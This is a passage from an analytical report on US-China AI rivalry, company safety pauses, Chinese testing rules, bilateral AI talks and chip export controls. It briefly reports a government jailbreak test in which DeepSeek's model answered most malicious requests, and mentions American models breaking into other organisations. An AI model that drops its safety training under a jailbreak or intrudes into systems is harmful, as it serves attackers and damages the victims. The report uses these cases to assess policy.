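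The August pause did little to reduce OpenAI's lead over China. Two weeks of progress at the recent pace equals about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and the best Chinese models were at least six months behind. An American rival could have gained more from those two weeks, but Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at about the same time, which must have reduced the competitive disadvantage of pausing. OpenAI took a bigger risk in September, when it said, without setting a date, that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

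All these decisions followed a failure, and in several cases the victims were outsiders who could complain or sue. A company in that position has reasons to pause that are unrelated to concern for the long term. The pauses are therefore good evidence that competition doesn't prevent a developer from reacting to an accident, but much weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model because it expected trouble. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of that, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model.

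Four decisions at two companies within a few months are also a small sample. In the same year, one of those companies weakened its promise to pause and then paused anyway, which suggests that written policies don't reliably predict what a company will do under pressure.

### How China enters the argument about slowing down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Employees have also written a letter, titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

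A company can accept outside evaluators on its own because doing so puts it at little disadvantage to its rivals. Coordination requires the participation of the other American companies, and global cooperation that of China. Amodei also wants a strict ban on chip sales to China. If a long lead gives American companies time for safety work, as Anthropic argues, such a ban would let them slow down without falling behind China.

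The Trump administration has so far not used the American lead to allow more time for safety work. In late September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed that it was a year or more ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If he believes that figure, which is longer than most measured lags, he could allow American companies several months of extra testing and still expect to be ahead. He has instead insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. One president's attitude doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that a government can think it has a long lead and still not want to use it for caution.

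Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A better American model can help to find and fix security weaknesses, but American models had themselves broken into other organisations that summer, so faster American development isn't always safer.

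Trump was less consistent in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI). The same week he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable" rules (ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*). Back in Washington he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super".

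Some Americans want to slow AI development regardless of what China does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

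China may therefore affect American safety work most through the laws that Congress doesn't pass. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove the disadvantage a careful company now has against less careful domestic rivals. If fear of China blocks such a rule, Chinese competition makes American companies less careful even when the rival they are watching is American. This depends on whether the fear changes votes. Trump says he also dislikes regulation for its effect on innovation, so he might oppose the same laws even if China had no AI industry.

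### Safety rules and testing in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of a generative AI service and file details with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. A technical standard published in 2024 sets out the tests. The developer draws up at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

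Most of the 31 risks concern what a model writes, such as political subversion, discrimination or leaks of private information. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exclude research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't have covered an accident like OpenAI's, which happened during a test. But the Chinese authorities can make companies withdraw products that fall under their rules. In July 2026, as new rules on humanlike AI services approached, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable humanlike custom agents, the South China Morning Post reported.

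For more extreme dangers, China relies on voluntary commitments, as the United States largely does. In May 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that included testing their models for safety. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework in July 2025 for managing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

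Publication of safety results has lagged behind the promises. By a count Anthropic cites, few leading Chinese labs had published any as of 2025. DeepSeek published tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* that September, eight months after releasing the model for download, so the published results could help researchers but couldn't influence the decision to release it.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. The model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek has since replaced that model. CAISI isn't neutral, but the difference is too large for its choice of questions to explain.

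The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−. The grades therefore differed more among American companies than between Meta and DeepSeek. Companies score higher if they publish their policies and test results, so the index partly measures openness, and a developer that tests thoroughly in private would do badly.

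The chip shortage probably doesn't explain the lack of Chinese testing, so open sales probably wouldn't make Chinese models safer by leading to more testing. One attempt at AISI's simulated cyberattack cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so a thousand attempts would cost less than $1,200, which even a company very short of compute can afford. Research that requires training a model again and again is much more expensive, and a shortage may well limit it.

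Staff probably limit testing more than chips do, since DeepSeek has far fewer employees than Anthropic. Chinese developers also have less to gain from building safeguards into open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away. Extra chips would change neither. Developers in the two countries don't report safety spending on a common basis, so it isn't possible to tell whether Chinese companies devote a smaller share of their compute to safety or just have less compute overall.

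### What the two governments have agreed

Some supporters of chip controls think the controls make an agreement with China on AI more likely, because the United States can offer to relax them and can slow down without losing its lead. Critics think the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. The two governments have still talked while the controls were in force. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

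Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. After their May summit in Beijing, China confirmed a formal dialogue on governing AI. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Two months later, officials were still setting dates for the first talks under Trump, which they expected to hold in September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

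The September summit in Washington produced the clearest result. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry gave much the same account. The two sides differed mainly over the name. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", while the ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

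Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November don't match so well:

- **China.** In the official version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure that AI stays under human control. This is Xi's own remark. The only thing that both sides agree to in that account is to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.
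- **Bessent.** He told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA points out that neither government put this in a written statement.
- **Trump.** He announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference, but gave no details of what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them, KJZZ reports.

The United States hadn't published its own account of the talks when NDTV reported on them, so the dialogue and the incident channel are the only results both governments have confirmed. Neither requires developers to do anything, though the channel could help if, say, one country's agents broke into the other's computers. The agreement on military AI could matter more if it's real, but it would restrict how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies build it.

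Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that talks without results suit Beijing, whose goal was to drag things out and keep talking. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said that Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that more controls would follow. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States wants to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems a fair description of what Bessent said, though an American official would see nothing wrong with that goal.

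### Chips as a bargaining matter

The United States and China have mostly dealt with chips and AI safety separately. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), neither Chinese officials' account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chip controls. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The January rule on H200 sales excluded military use but didn't require any commitment on AI safety from Beijing.

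Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 again was part of a trade deal that covered Chinese magnets. The United States can therefore get concessions from Beijing in exchange for chips, and a future administration could ask for safety measures. China wants relief from the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in a syndicated article carried by NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral" of additional controls. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), the Institute for Progress expected almost a third of China's advanced compute to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, so easing the new limits on renting would be a valuable offer.

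An offer of H200s would be worth less. Bessent himself noted how few of them China had ordered while it tried to build its own chips. Blackwell chips would probably interest Beijing more, but the United States would give up more of its lead by selling them. This makes chips an awkward reward, because that lead is supposed to make slowing down safe.

Beijing would also have to believe that an American offer would last. KJZZ describes a cabinet split between Lutnick, who favours selling chips, and the more hawkish Bessent. Congress is considering a ban on the most advanced chips, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while the Americans decided what they wanted. On 23 November Nvidia brought Huang back as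 chief executive after Trump lobbied for his return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports. If Beijing expects to get more chips without giving anything in return, it has less reason to make promises about safety to get them.

### Retaliation over minerals

The best evidence that chip controls damage relations is China's retaliation over critical minerals. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in chips and military equipment, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban came less than three weeks after Biden and Xi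 had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither side withdrew from that agreement in response to the new chip controls.

Tariffs caused the larger dispute of 2025. China restricted seven rare-earth elements that April, after Trump announced new tariffs, and widened the restrictions in October. In the trade truce that followed, China committed to effectively lift its controls on minerals and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Supplies haven't fully recovered. In September 2026 the two governments were still discussing shortages of rare earths, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

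China responded differently to the new chip rule of November 2026, which took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, and it could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, three days before that deadline, it extended the suspension to 27 January.

A tighter chip rule doesn't always lead to retaliation. Xi has his own reasons to want calm, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and he seems to trust his relationship with Trump. China's restraint may not last. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States. Exporters still need licences, and sales to the American military remain illegal.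 Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip rule goes further.

Mineral controls have given China real influence, since they helped make Washington back down in last year's trade war, but the threat they pose is to trade. Officials kept talking about AI in both 2024 and 2026 despite the quarrel over chips, which counts against the view that chip controls make agreement impossible. It's harder to know whether the talks would have achieved more without those controls, because the two governments began official talks on AI only after October 2022, when China could no longer freely buy current American chips.

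Open sales would remove one of Beijing's main grievances, but also the most obvious thing the United States could offer in exchange for a safety agreement. They might also make an agreement easier to check. If the two countries ever agreed to limit the compute developers use for training, each would need to know roughly how much the other had. Legal sales leave invoices, whereas nobody can count smuggled chips precisely. American inspectors would still have to count Huawei's chips, though, and estimates of those differ widely too.
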